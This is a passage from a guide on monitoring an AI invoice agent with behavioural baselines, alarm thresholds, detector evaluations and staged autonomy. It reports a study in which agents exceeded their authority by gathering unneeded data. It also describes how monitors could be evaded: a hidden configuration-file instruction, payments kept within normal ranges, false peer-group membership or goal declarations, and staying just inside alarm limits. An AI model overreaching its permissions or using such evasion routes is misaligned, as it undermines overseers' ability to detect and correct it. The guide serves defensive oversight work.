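If operators count only tasks that start and finish inside the observation window, a short window makes the agent's work look quicker and simpler than it is, because the missing tasks are the longest and most complicated ones. Suppose a disputed invoice can stay open for ten working days while the supplier replies. A 15-day window will include the ten-day disputes that begin in the first five days and miss the other two-thirds. A 50-day window would miss only a fifth.

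Operators can remove this bias by waiting for every task that began in the window to finish. They should still make the window several times as long as the longest task. Otherwise, most of the disputes will overlap and may share a cause, such as one supplier's billing error.

The table below applies the calculation to the invoice agent, assuming 200 tasks a day, 21 working days a month and a longest task of ten working days. The requirements for each tier are examples, and a company would have to choose its own.

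| Tier | Tasks required | Month-ends required | Multiple of longest task | Window in working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 (3 days) | None | 2 (20 days) | 20, or four weeks |
| 2 | 2,995 (15 days) | 1 (21 days) | 3 (30 days) | 30, or six weeks |
| 3 | 9,150 (46 days) | 2 (42 days) | 4 (40 days) | 46, or about nine weeks |
| 4 | 9,150 (46 days) | 3 (63 days) | 5 (50 days) | 63, or about three months |

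The window lengthens with the tier only because the requirements increase. Task volume can have a larger effect than the tier. Moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 makes the window about three times as long, while cutting the volume to 20 tasks a day makes the Tier 4 window seven times as long. At that volume, even the Tier 1 window would be longer than the 20 days in the table.

The rule should therefore require more evidence as the agent's autonomy increases, and operators should work out how many days they need to collect it. A company that sets the number of weeks directly from the autonomy tier will make its busy agents wait unnecessarily and promote its quiet ones too early.

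### When the window would last 21 months

A Tier 4 agent that investigates disputed accounts might complete 20 long tasks a day and use its most dangerous tool in 0.1% of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing five uses, the operators would need to observe 9,150 tasks, which would take about 458 working days, or roughly 21 months. The same chance of seeing at least one use would take 150 working days, or about seven months.

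Few configurations are likely to last 21 months. A new model or an added tool could make much of the record obsolete long before the window ended. There seem to be no good figures on how long configurations last, but AWS suggests updating baselines weekly for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for stable ones.

The easiest remedy is often to keep requiring human approval for the dangerous tool. The agent would use it about nine times in 458 working days. If a clerk spent ten minutes on each request, approvals would take an hour and a half over those 21 months, far less work than building a good baseline for the tool. Strictly speaking, the agent would then be at Tier 3, which may be the right tier for it. The company could also narrow the permission, for example by limiting the tool to amounts the company can afford to lose.

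This remedy works less well if the agent has many rare tools, or if it uses them at night when nobody is available to approve anything. The company might then pool observations from several copies of the agent. If ten subsidiaries each ran the same configuration on 20 tasks a day, they would complete 9,150 tasks in 46 working days. A Tier 4 agent that needed three month-ends would still need three months, however many copies the company pooled.

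Baselines for short-lived copies almost have to be pooled. According to ARMO, a security vendor, Kubernetes, which starts and stops copies of a program as needed, replaces each copy before it can establish its own baseline.

The copies have to be alike, though. In Sharif's draft, agents with a common purpose, deployment, framework or role can form a peer group with its own baseline. A common role is not enough to justify pooling, because two agents that do the same job may run on different models. Attackers can also exploit membership, since an agent that falsely joins a group with more varied behaviour gets a more permissive baseline. Sharif therefore requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members.

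Even identical configurations may face different work. If the ten subsidiaries used the dangerous tool at the same rate, the chance of all five uses coming from a single subsidiary would be 1 in 10,000. If all five did come from one, the operators should conclude that this subsidiary is different and that the pooled rate describes none of the ten. Copies that keep notes will also behave more differently from each other over time. Operators can limit these problems by pooling the data for the baseline but comparing each copy with it separately, so that a fault in one copy is not hidden by the average.

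The operators can also create tasks that need the rare tool, as they did for changes of bank details. One such task a week would give them five uses in five weeks. AWS's graduated-autonomy design does something similar in live systems. It inserts artificial cases with a known correct response into a small share of the agent's traffic, checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order, and keeps the results out of the production figures. This is harder for long tasks, because an investigation that takes 60 calls may have many acceptable sequences of calls. And since artificial cases don't count towards the tool's normal rate, somebody would still have to set a frequency limit by hand.

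### Promoting the agent in stages

The remaining remedy is to start the agent at a lower tier and collect the evidence while a person is still checking its actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from agencies in the Five Eyes countries, recommends this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which first published the guidance, summarises the approach as deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks.

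The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "progressive deployment". They advise operators to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to restrict what the agent can do, for instance with limited APIs or a sandbox. Operators should then widen its access and autonomy in phases, while people keep overseeing it. This is meant to limit the risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations. The guidance sets no durations, so a company following it still needs a calculation like the one above to decide when each phase ends.

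The guidance also limits how far the phases should go, advising against letting agents take high-impact actions without prior human approval and recommending that organisations use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing a supplier's bank details is not low-risk, so a company that followed the advice would keep the invoice agent at Tier 3 at most, and might well keep requiring approval for payments too.

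A staged promotion saves the most time if evidence from one tier counts towards the next. Under the illustrative table, the invoice agent could start at Tier 1, then move to Tier 2 after 30 working days and Tier 3 after 46. It could reach Tier 4 after 63 if the company ignored the advice on high-impact actions. Restarting the count at each promotion would more than double the total.

The objection is that approval steps change the behaviour the operators record. At Tier 2, the agent may match an invoice at ten o'clock and wait until three for a clerk to approve the payment, but at Tier 3 it schedules the payment within seconds. If the operators had set an alarm for unusually fast payments, nearly every payment on the first day after promotion would trigger it.

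Some of the agent's behaviour may never appear in the lower-tier log. If a clerk refuses a duplicate payment, the operators can't see how the agent would have behaved after making it. The clerk's corrections also keep errors out of the ledger and may end up in the agent's notes. When the clerk leaves, more errors will stay in the data the agent reads, and its behaviour may change in response. In a design like AWS's, where low-tier agents can't see the more powerful tools, the lower-tier log contains nothing about those tools.

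A lower-tier baseline transfers only in part. The agent's proposed actions, and the data sources it reads before proposing them, should carry over reasonably well because both come before the approval. Its timing, retries and behaviour after an action takes effect are much less likely to carry over.

The company can test how much of the baseline carries over by comparing the first 1,000 tasks after promotion, about five working days' worth, with the last 1,000 before it. If the agent read the contract archive in 13% of tasks before and 10% after, the difference would be about two standard errors. That is worth a look but isn't conclusive, because with twelve tools and data sources to compare, there is close to an even chance that at least one would differ by that much through luck. A difference of three standard errors, or one that persists into the second week, is a better reason to restart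 that part of the baseline.

The comparison is easier to interpret if the company removes one approval step at a time. It might first let the agent post invoices alone, then book accruals and then schedule payments. If contract reads fall after the first change, the operators know which change to investigate. The log should record which approval settings applied to each task so that the stages can be separated later. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy during development, so the company could try the Tier 3 settings in its sandbox before using them on real payments.

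Each change of tier alters the conditions under which operators observe an agent, so frequent changes would spoil the baseline record. In AWS's design, an agent must score five points above the bottom of a tier's range to enter it, but drops out of it only when its score falls to the bottom of the range. This gap stops an agent near the boundary from moving back and forth between tiers.

### Reviewing often without shortening the window

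Observing riskier agents for longer may seem to conflict with advice to check them more often. NHIMG's *What should teams do when AI agent baselines keep drifting?*, from a website about non-human identities, recommends "narrower baselines and faster review cycles" for high-risk agents, such as those that can trigger transactions or change records. It would allow more variation in low-impact assistants if people always review their output before using it.

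Operators can set the length of the window and the frequency of review separately. The invoice agent's baseline at Tier 4 could cover three months, and the operators could review it every month, each time adding the newest month and dropping the oldest. They would then have enough past changes of bank details to compare new ones with, and would still learn of a shift in common behaviour within weeks.

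If a narrower baseline means tighter limits on what counts as normal, operators need a longer window to collect enough observations to set those limits. Otherwise, many of the alarms will be false. Staff who keep dismissing false alarms will soon stop reading them, which is worse for a high-risk agent than for a harmless one.

Recent behaviour also needs checking much more often than once a month. On a normal day, the invoice agent reads the contract archive in about 26 tasks, with a standard deviation of about five. If it did so in 45, the operators should hear about it the same day. They can learn very little about changes of bank details from a single day, because at least one change occurs on about 18% of days even when nothing is wrong. Sharif's one-day and 90-day baselines allow for both frequent and rare behaviour.

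The review intervals in the Agentic Profile are minimum requirements, and the yearly interval for Tier 2 looks too long. In a year at that tier, the invoice agent would process about 50,000 invoices, and its suppliers, instructions and possibly its model would change. A quarterly review would take little more work and would let the company consider promoting the agent sooner. At Tier 4, the monthly review should happen a few days after month-end, so that each review includes a new set of accruals.

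## Describe normal behaviour, set alarms and test them

By the end of the observation window, the invoice agent's operators have traces from thousands of tasks. To compare new behaviour with these traces, the operators have to reduce them to a few dozen numbers, decide how far each number may move before it triggers an alarm, and test the alarms.

### What to measure

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft Agentic Profile names five metrics, which fill the first five rows of the table. The operators can compute the other four quantities from the same traces.

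| Quantity | Normal value for the invoice agent | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action velocity (actions in a given time) | About 1,200 calls a day | A loop, or bulk copying of data | One harmful action at normal speed |
| Permission escalation rate (attempts to get or use extra access) | None | An intruder looking for more access | Misuse of access the agent already has |
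| Cross-boundary invocations (calls to systems outside the agent's own) | About 180 payments and 24 emails a day | A new outside destination | A payment to a thief through the usual bank portal |
| Delegation depth (successive hand-offs to other agents) | None | Work passed to an agent with wider access | Anything the agent does itself |
| Exception rate (share of calls that fail) | About 1% | A broken tool, or an attacker trying things out | Harmful calls that succeed |
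| Tool mix | Contract archive in 13% of tasks, refunds in 0.5% | A lasting change in how the agent works | The right tool used wrongly |
| Arguments | Payments between £40 and £18,000 | An unfamiliar account or amount | A wrong value within the usual range |
| Volume of data read | One supplier record, in 6% of tasks | Bulk copying | Small thefts spread over many tasks |
| Transitions between tools | Posting nearly always follows matching | Skipped or reordered steps | The usual steps with wrong values |

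The most obvious fraud, an unrequested change of bank details followed by a payment, would leave all five of the Profile's metrics normal. The agent would work at its usual speed, use only permissions it has, hand nothing to another agent, get no errors, and contact a bank portal that it uses 180 times a day. The tool mix would hardly change either, because the agent legitimately changes bank details on about 18% of days. Only the arguments and the transitions would look unusual.

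Two of the five measures, permission escalation rate and delegation depth, need no statistics for this agent because they are normally zero. Any other value should trigger an alarm.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much a detector gains from reading the arguments. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. The paper reports results as AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a crude fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.64. The same type of detector scored 0.92 when it used the text of the arguments and responses. Small substitutions were still hard to detect. The detector caught 21 of the 57 attacks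 that changed only a tool's inputs, for instance by swapping one file path for another.

Leaving out the arguments also causes false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for stolen memories on ordinary work. The detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled a stored fact and then sent a message. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that leaks a secret, and only the recipient differs. Some models routinely look something up before they act, so they set off the detector far more often than others. The invoice agent's emails pose the same problem, so the operators should compare each recipient with the addresses in the supplier register.

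### How much an agent varies when nothing is wrong

Alarm limits have to allow for ordinary variation, which comes partly from the invoices and partly from the model's randomness. Repeating the same task shows how much of the variation comes from the model.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, producing 1,140 traces. The tasks included looking up contacts, scheduling meetings and calculating the value of stock. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. To compare the order of tool calls in each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1.

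The average similarity was 0.87, a difference of about one call in seven. For example, if the invoice agent made its usual six calls in one run and added a contract read in the next, the similarity would be 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. The overlap was 0.52 for vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The choice of model affected arguments less than the clarity of the request did, although Llama 3.3 70B was clearly less consistent than the others in its order of calls.

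The final answers were almost never worded the same, even when the calls were the same. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) found the same instability in two small models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, which answered each prompt 20 or 30 times without calling any tools. At a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, 30 runs would give about seven different answers from gpt-4o-mini (24% of the number of runs) and three from llama3.1-8b (9%). Rewording the prompts raised these percentages to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different. Because the models called no tools, these figures are weak evidence of how much an agent's actions vary, but they are a good reason to keep the wording of answers out of a baseline.

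Yagubyan found that variation in the order of calls predicted failure, but variation in arguments didn't. Tasks with a consistent order succeeded 90.2% of the time, and the rest 61.2%. In Zavrak's data, though, the arguments and responses held most of the evidence of an attack. These findings can both be true because some arguments can acceptably vary more than others. The invoice agent can phrase an email in a hundred acceptable ways, but a supplier number has one correct value. The operators should set loose limits for free text and check identifiers and amounts exactly. The amount posted should equal the amount extracted, and the account paid should be the one in the supplier register. These checks work from the first day and would catch many of the substitutions that Zavrak's detector missed.

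Yagubyan also recommends watching only the first two calls, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. This would detect a confused agent with little monitoring, but it would miss the invoice agent's serious damage, which comes after the agent has read the mailbox and extracted figures.

The models in both studies are old, and Yagubyan's tools were simulated, so the company should measure its own agent, for example by running 50 past invoices through the sandbox ten times each. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes such repeated runs to find how much variation is normal, separately for each class of scenario and each state of the agent's accumulated memory.

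Operators can track the overall tool mix with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of shares and is zero when they are identical. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) used it to compare the kinds of action that several agents took. Two samples of 25 traces from the same agent typically differed by 0.060 to 0.069, while different agents differed by 0.149 to 0.244. A few dozen traces were therefore enough to tell one agent from another, but they wouldn't reveal a change in the use of a rare tool. If the invoice agent started changing bank details ten times as often, its mix of calls would move by only about 0.02.

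### A separate baseline for each type of task

The invoice agent reads the contract archive in 13% of tasks on average, but the rate varies by type of invoice. It might be 2% for routine invoices, 70% for disputed ones and 18% for foreign ones. Across all types, the agent usually makes about 26 reads a day, with a standard deviation of about five.

A single baseline pooled across all invoices can raise false alarms and miss real changes in the agent's behaviour. If disputes doubled from 15% to 30% of invoices one week, replacing routine ones, the agent would read the archive in about 46 tasks a day. This is four standard deviations above normal and would trigger an alarm, even though the agent was treating each invoice as before. If the agent instead started reading contracts for 6% of routine invoices rather than 2%, the daily total across all invoices would rise by only about six, well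 within its usual range. Among the day's 160 routine invoices, however, the count would rise from about three to about ten, which is 3.6 standard deviations above normal.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for governing agents as they run, calls this a goal-conditioned baseline. For each goal, the software records how often the agent uses each tool and takes each kind of step. It compares the recent shares of each tool and step with the baseline using Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance above. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, to check whether values in one sample tend to be higher than in another. A change in behaviour counts as suspicious when the goal has stayed the same.

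An agent could evade this comparison by declaring a new goal, so MI9 accepts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the declared change. The invoice company can more simply determine the type of invoice from the sender's country and the clerks' dispute list, neither of which the agent can edit.

The idea is sound, but MI9's results add little support for it. Wang and colleagues tested the whole framework on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, and reported that it detected 99.81% of violations. They also reported a false-alarm rate of 0.0121%, or about one in 8,000, which 1,033 scenarios can't produce. Presumably 0.0121 is a fraction, equal to about 1.2%. *TripletAD* (2026), which tried to locate the failing step in traces from two kinds of agent, offers some indirect support. For every method tested, a detector trained on both kinds was less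 accurate on household tasks than one trained on those tasks alone.

Dividing the data by type leaves fewer examples of each. The invoice agent handles ten foreign invoices a day, so collecting 1,000 would take 100 working days. The operators should use only a few types, which the agent treats differently, and keep a single baseline across all types for rare tools such as refunds.

### What the order of calls adds

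The simplest sequence baseline is a table of transitions. For each tool, the operators count how often every other tool comes next and divide by the total. If the invoice agent matched 950 invoices and posted 931 of them immediately afterwards, the transition from matching to posting has a probability of 98%. A trace with several improbable transitions is worth reviewing.

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, applied this to 347 traces from a general-purpose agent's eight days of real work. To keep the table small, Deng classed each of the 3,015 steps as explore, execute, plan or verify. Four classes allow only 16 pairs, so a few hundred traces can fill most of the table.

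The clearest finding was that the agent rarely checked its work. After an execute step, it took another execute step 68% of the time and a verify step only 2.1% of the time. Counting the steps in each class would show that verification was rare (3.3% of steps), but not that it rarely came right after an execute step, where it would be most useful. In the invoice agent, a fall in the share of payments that follow a successful match would be a similar warning.

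Deng also found one sequence associated with failure: planning, exploring and planning again. The agent succeeded in 35 of the 42 tasks that contained it (83.3%) and in 286 of the other 305 (93.8%). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with dozens of possible sequences to test, chance alone would probably make at least one significant at the 5% level. Partway through the study, Deng also switched on software that corrected the agent's behaviour. The 101 traces from before and the 246 from after add up to 347, the total number of tasks, so the transition table apparently mixes two configurations. The lack of verification reappeared in 2,000 public traces from SWE-agent, a coding agent, but the planning pattern couldn't appear there because every step that SWE-agent takes is a command.

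Posting an invoice and changing bank details are both execute steps, so broad classes hide the most important difference in the invoice agent's work. The operators should therefore use broad classes for ordinary behaviour and classify the dangerous tools separately.

Checking individual transitions also misses patterns spread over several steps. A thief could have the agent change the bank details, read a purchase order and then schedule the payment, and each transition might look ordinary. The payment could also belong to the next day's task, in a different trace. To catch this, the operators need a history for each supplier as well as each task, so they can look for any payment within two days of a bank change. Fifty replayed bank changes are too few to show how rare such payments normally are, so the hand-written rule that forbids them is a better safeguard.

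### How many false alarms to expect

A common practice is to trigger an alarm when a metric is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the metric is normally distributed, this happens by chance in 0.27% of checks. For ten metrics checked every hour, the expected number of false alarms per agent per day is:

10 × 24 × 0.0027 = 0.65

One false alarm every day and a half from one agent is tolerable, but a company with 500 agents would get 324 a day. At five minutes each, they would take 27 hours to check.

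The company can cut the alarms to ten a day by widening the limits to about 3.9 standard deviations, but it would then miss more real problems. Alternatively, checking the same metrics daily instead of hourly reduces the alarms to about 13.5 a day, but can delay them by up to a day. Hourly checks are worth keeping for irreversible actions.

Another option is to combine the metrics into one score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that expresses each signal in standard deviations from its normal average and adds them up. With ten metrics, this gives one chance of a false alarm per check instead of ten, but it dilutes a deviation that affects only one metric. If the metrics are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so a rise of four standard deviations in one metric raises the sum by only about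 1.3 standard deviations. Metrics for dangerous tools should therefore keep their own alarms.

The three-standard-deviation rule works badly for rare events because their counts aren't normally distributed. The invoice agent changes bank details 0.2 times a day, or 0.025 times per working hour. The standard deviation of the hourly count is about 0.16, so the upper limit is 0.5 and every change triggers an alarm. It works better to count by the week and use the Poisson distribution, which suits rare independent events. With one change expected per week, four or more would occur by chance in about one week a year. An alarm set at four changes would therefore raise few false alarms, but it would miss a theft that needs only one change.

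For other metrics, the operators can set the limit directly from the data, without assuming a distribution. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter* sets its limit so that the share of normal traces scoring above it matches a target false-alarm rate. With a target of 1% and 1,000 normal traces, the limit is the score that only ten traces exceeded. This works well when the target rate is fairly high, but estimating a limit that normal behaviour crosses once in 12,000 checks would take several times 12,000 observations.

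### How long a real change takes to show

Tight limits don't help if there are too few tasks to distinguish a change from luck. To compare a tool's share of tasks in two periods of equal length, the number of tasks needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new shares. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting the change, to 80%.

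| Change in a tool's share of tasks | Tasks in each period | Working days for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | About 140 | Less than 1 |
| 5% to 7% | About 2,200 | 11 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 | 117 |

A long baseline speeds up detection a little. If the operators already have 12,600 tasks from a three-month window, they need only about 1,400 new ones to detect the rise from 5% to 7%, which takes seven days instead of 11. Detecting a doubling in the use of a rare tool will still take months, however long the baseline is.

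These figures assume that tasks are independent, but invoices often aren't, as with the ten refunds for one faulty batch. For groups of *m* tasks with a correlation of ρ within each group, statisticians multiply the required number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 2,200 tasks to about 4,200 and from 11 days to 21.

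The operators seldom know the correlation, but they can see its effect in the daily counts. If the daily number of archive reads has a standard deviation of eight when independent tasks would give about five, the variance is roughly 2.8 times as large, and they need about 2.8 times as many tasks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more thorough approach for dependent data: looking for a change in how each observation relates to the ones before it.

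Operators can test for a change at any time, without waiting for a fixed period to end. *Sequential statistical inference* treats monitoring as a search for the moment when behaviour changed, with an alarm threshold that balances false alarms against delay in detection. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM in monitors that learn only from successful runs.

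For archive reads, the operators could keep a running total, known as a CUSUM. Each day they would subtract 28.5 (the average of 26 plus half a standard deviation) from the count and add the result to the total, resetting the total to zero whenever it went negative. They would trigger an alarm when the total passed 25, and keep a second total for falls. If the daily average rose from 26 to 31, the CUSUM would take about ten days to detect it. A limit of three standard deviations on each day's count would take about 44 days on average, because a single day's count would rarely exceed it. Normal variation would trigger the CUSUM about once in 465 days, and the daily limit about once in 370.

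### Error rates of published detectors

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to the invoice agent of several detectors built for abnormal agent traces. It was tested on a procurement agent that takes a request, finds the right category and budget level, and submits a proposal. The detector learns from normal traces which tools follow which, and under what conditions. It flags a new trace if the order is unfamiliar, or if the order is familiar but the contents are inconsistent with each other. A language model does part of the checking.

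Liu and colleagues don't state how many normal traces the detector flagged, but we can estimate it from their other figures. With GPT-OSS-120B doing the checking, the detector caught 93.3% of 300 abnormal traces, and 94.0% of its alarms were correct, so about 18 were false. The overall accuracy implies that the test included about 300 normal traces, so the false-alarm rate was about 6%.

| Detector and test | Abnormal traces caught | Normal traces flagged | False alarms a day at 200 tasks |
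|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, procurement, GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | About 6% | 12 |
| Liu and colleagues, procurement, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.3% | About 1% | 2 |
| Zavrak, main dataset, XGBoost | 92.7% | 7.1% | 14 |
| Zavrak, main dataset, random forest | 96.6% | 19.1% | 38 |
| Zavrak, second dataset, random forest | 61.3% | 21.1% | 42 |

XGBoost and random forest are standard methods that combine many decision trees. Zavrak trained them on labelled attacks, which most companies don't have. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detectors may have learned to recognise that model's style.

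Even the better detectors would be hard to use in practice. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 93.3% of attacks and flagged 6% of normal tasks would raise about 64 false alarms for every correct one. In the laboratory, 94% of its alarms were correct because half the traces were abnormal. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven works on such detectors and found that test sets like this are typical. Where test sets mixed normal and abnormal traces, between 16.5% and 86.3% were abnormal, and none of the works varied the proportion. Only one work tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

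In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at a security conference in March 2026, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a system that monitors production agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. It reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, without reading customers' prompts. More than 12,000 agents are active each day, according to a third-party summary of the transcript with the same title (2026). With that many agents, checking ten metrics for each agent every hour against limits of three standard deviations would produce about 7,800 false alarms a day.

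According to the summary, the system keeps baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation, and ranks each session by its combined deviation from all three. The most useful measures were simple, such as how often an agent queried the database, what share of the data it read and how rarely agents touched the fields it read. A query complexity score failed because agents write their own queries, so it measured the agents' design rather than anyone's intentions. New agents produced many false alarms for about 14 days.

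Thirty alerts a day is partly a choice, though. The speakers advised tuning a detector until it produces the desired number of alerts, and any system can reach 30 by showing only the 30 highest-ranked alerts. The summary doesn't give the number of attacks the system missed or the number of alerts that were real. Detection also took 12 to 24 hours, which would be too slow to stop most of the invoice agent's payments.

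### The acceptance test

Operators should test their alarms before anyone relies on them, to find out how often the alarms go off on normal days and how often they catch a real problem.

To measure false alarms, the operators compute the limits from the observation window and apply them, unchanged, to later days. They shouldn't use days from the window itself, because a trace that helped set a limit is less likely to exceed it. During the test, a clerk still approves the agent's actions and checks whether each alarm was false. If the company will tolerate one false alarm a week, or 0.2 per working day, 15 working days without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The test days should include a month-end.

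Holding out whole days for testing is better than holding out random tasks. When Zavrak divided sessions at random, the detector without access to content scored 0.90, but it scored only 0.64 when no task appeared in both the training and the test data. It had learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. A random split of invoices would likewise put invoices from the same supplier and the same morning in both sets. The operators could also hold out a few suppliers entirely to test the alarms on new suppliers.

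To measure detection, they plant a known deviation for every declared tool and data source:

| Entry | Planted deviation | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract figures | The script connects to an outside address | The "other" count, normally zero |
| Match to purchase order | The agent skips matching in an extra tenth of tasks | Tool mix, or the transition to posting |
| Post invoice | The amount is 3% above the invoice | Comparison with the extracted amount |
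| Schedule payment | The agent pays the same invoice twice | The supplier's payment history |
| Email supplier | The recipient is not in the register | Argument check |
| Request refund | Ten refunds in a day | Daily count |
| Change bank details | A change with no request, then a payment | Hand-written rule |
| Book accruals | An accrual in the middle of the month | Calendar rule |
| Invoice mailbox | The agent reads 50 old messages | Volume of data read |
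| Purchase-order database | The agent reads other suppliers' orders | Argument check |
| Supplier register | The agent reads 500 records in one task | Volume of data read |
| Contract archive | The agent reads contracts for 6% of routine invoices | Baseline for routine invoices |

Editing copies of normal traces is the quickest way to create test deviations, but it tests only the alarms. Making the agent misbehave in the sandbox also tests whether the logs record what happened. The company should run at least a few of these sandbox tests, and someone other than the monitor's designer should choose the deviations. That person should also see the alarm limits and try to stay just inside them.

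Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. They planted 140 abnormal sequences, and the detector caught 132, or 94.3%. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings.

A single figure like this can hide a serious gap. If the invoice company planted 20 deviations for each of its twelve entries and caught 228 of the 240, its detection rate would be 95%. But the alarms might have caught every deviation for eleven entries and only eight of the 20 changes to bank details. The company should therefore report the results separately for each entry.

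Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of doubt. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested software that finds unauthorised AI agents on employees' computers. The software detected all 12 agents, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 74% to 100%. It also flagged none of nine harmless programs, but by the same method its false-alarm rate could be as high as 34%. Catching all 20 planted deviations for an entry puts the lower limit of its detection rate at 83%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95% takes 59 detections without a miss. That is worth doing for payments and bank details, but probably not for accruals.

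The delay matters as much as the detection rate. The operators should measure the time from the first harmful action until a person who can stop the agent hears about it. They should then check that this delay is shorter than the time available to undo the action, which they worked out from the inventory.

### What no baseline detects

Some harm never appears as a deviation because the agent has always behaved that way. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that exceed their authority without an attacker. By "drift" they mean overreach within a task, not a change over time. They wrote 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that broke the limits. In one, an agent drafting a follow-up email already had the contact record it needed but also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

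Of the 13 models, those that completed the most tasks also overreached the most. Models with success rates above 90% crossed a limit in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they didn't need. The rates varied little between repeated runs, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model. This consistency is a problem for a baseline, because overreach would be one of the most stable features of the record, and the alarm would go off if the overreach stopped.

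Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so the figures don't show how often overreach happens in ordinary work. People who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them, so overreach wasn't always easy to avoid. Still, for 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one model run succeeded without crossing a limit, so most of the overreach was unnecessary. To find it in a baseline, somebody has to read a sample of traces and ask whether each step was needed.

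An agent can also cause harm while behaving normally. If a supplier sends a false invoice for £900 that matches a real purchase order, the agent has no reason to doubt it, so it reads, extracts, matches, posts and pays as usual. An attacker who knows the baseline can try to avoid detection by keeping each payment within the usual range and using suppliers the agent already pays. Better statistics won't help with these cases, because the measured quantities are the same for a genuine invoice and a false one.

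The company has to find such harm by checking outcomes instead of behaviour. It can compare its payments with suppliers' statements and have a clerk examine ten random invoices a day in full. If 1% of invoices went wrong in a way the clerk could recognise, the clerk would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 30 working days.

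## Renew the baseline when the agent or its surroundings change

A baseline describes one configuration of an agent under one kind of load. Within a year, the invoice company will probably replace its agent's model, reword the agent's instructions and add a tool. After each change, the operators have to decide how much of the baseline still applies. Discarding all of it would require two or three more months of observation, but keeping all of it could leave them with limits that no longer suit the agent.

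### What each change invalidates

| Change | What stays usable | What to observe again | How to monitor meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Inventory, hand-written rules, exact checks, task mix | Tool mix, order of calls, errors, timing | Approve irreversible actions; widen other limits |
| New prompt (the agent's instructions) | The same, plus any habits that a replay shows are unchanged | Task types that the new wording affects | Keep the old limits; expect alarms for those types |
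| New tool | Figures for tasks that don't need it | The tool, and the calls before and after it | A rule or approval for the tool |
| Wider permission | All observed frequencies | Any use of the new right | Alarm at the first use |
| New data source | Figures for tasks that don't read it | Reads of the source, and what the agent does next | Cap the volume read |
| New memory content | Rules and exact checks | Arguments that the notes could influence | Replay fixed tasks with and without the notes |
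| New user group | Figures for task types the groups share | Task mix, and any new type | A separate baseline for the group |
| Higher autonomy tier | Proposed actions, and the reads before them | Timing, retries, behaviour after an action | Remove one approval at a time |
| Tool with the same format but different results | Steps before the tool is called | The results, and every step that uses them | Fixed test calls; approve writes that depend on the tool |

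Part of the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's habits. Whichever model the agent runs on, a clerk should phone a supplier before changing its bank details, and the amount posted should always equal the amount extracted. The mix of routine, disputed and foreign invoices depends on the suppliers.

### Replacing the model

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes the strictest policy, intended for financial institutions. When the model's version changes, the institution suspends the agent, discards its baseline and builds a new one. The new baseline requires 500 traces for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the rest. A changed prompt also triggers revalidation. At every call, the software compares the prompt's hash with the registered hash and suspends the agent if they differ.

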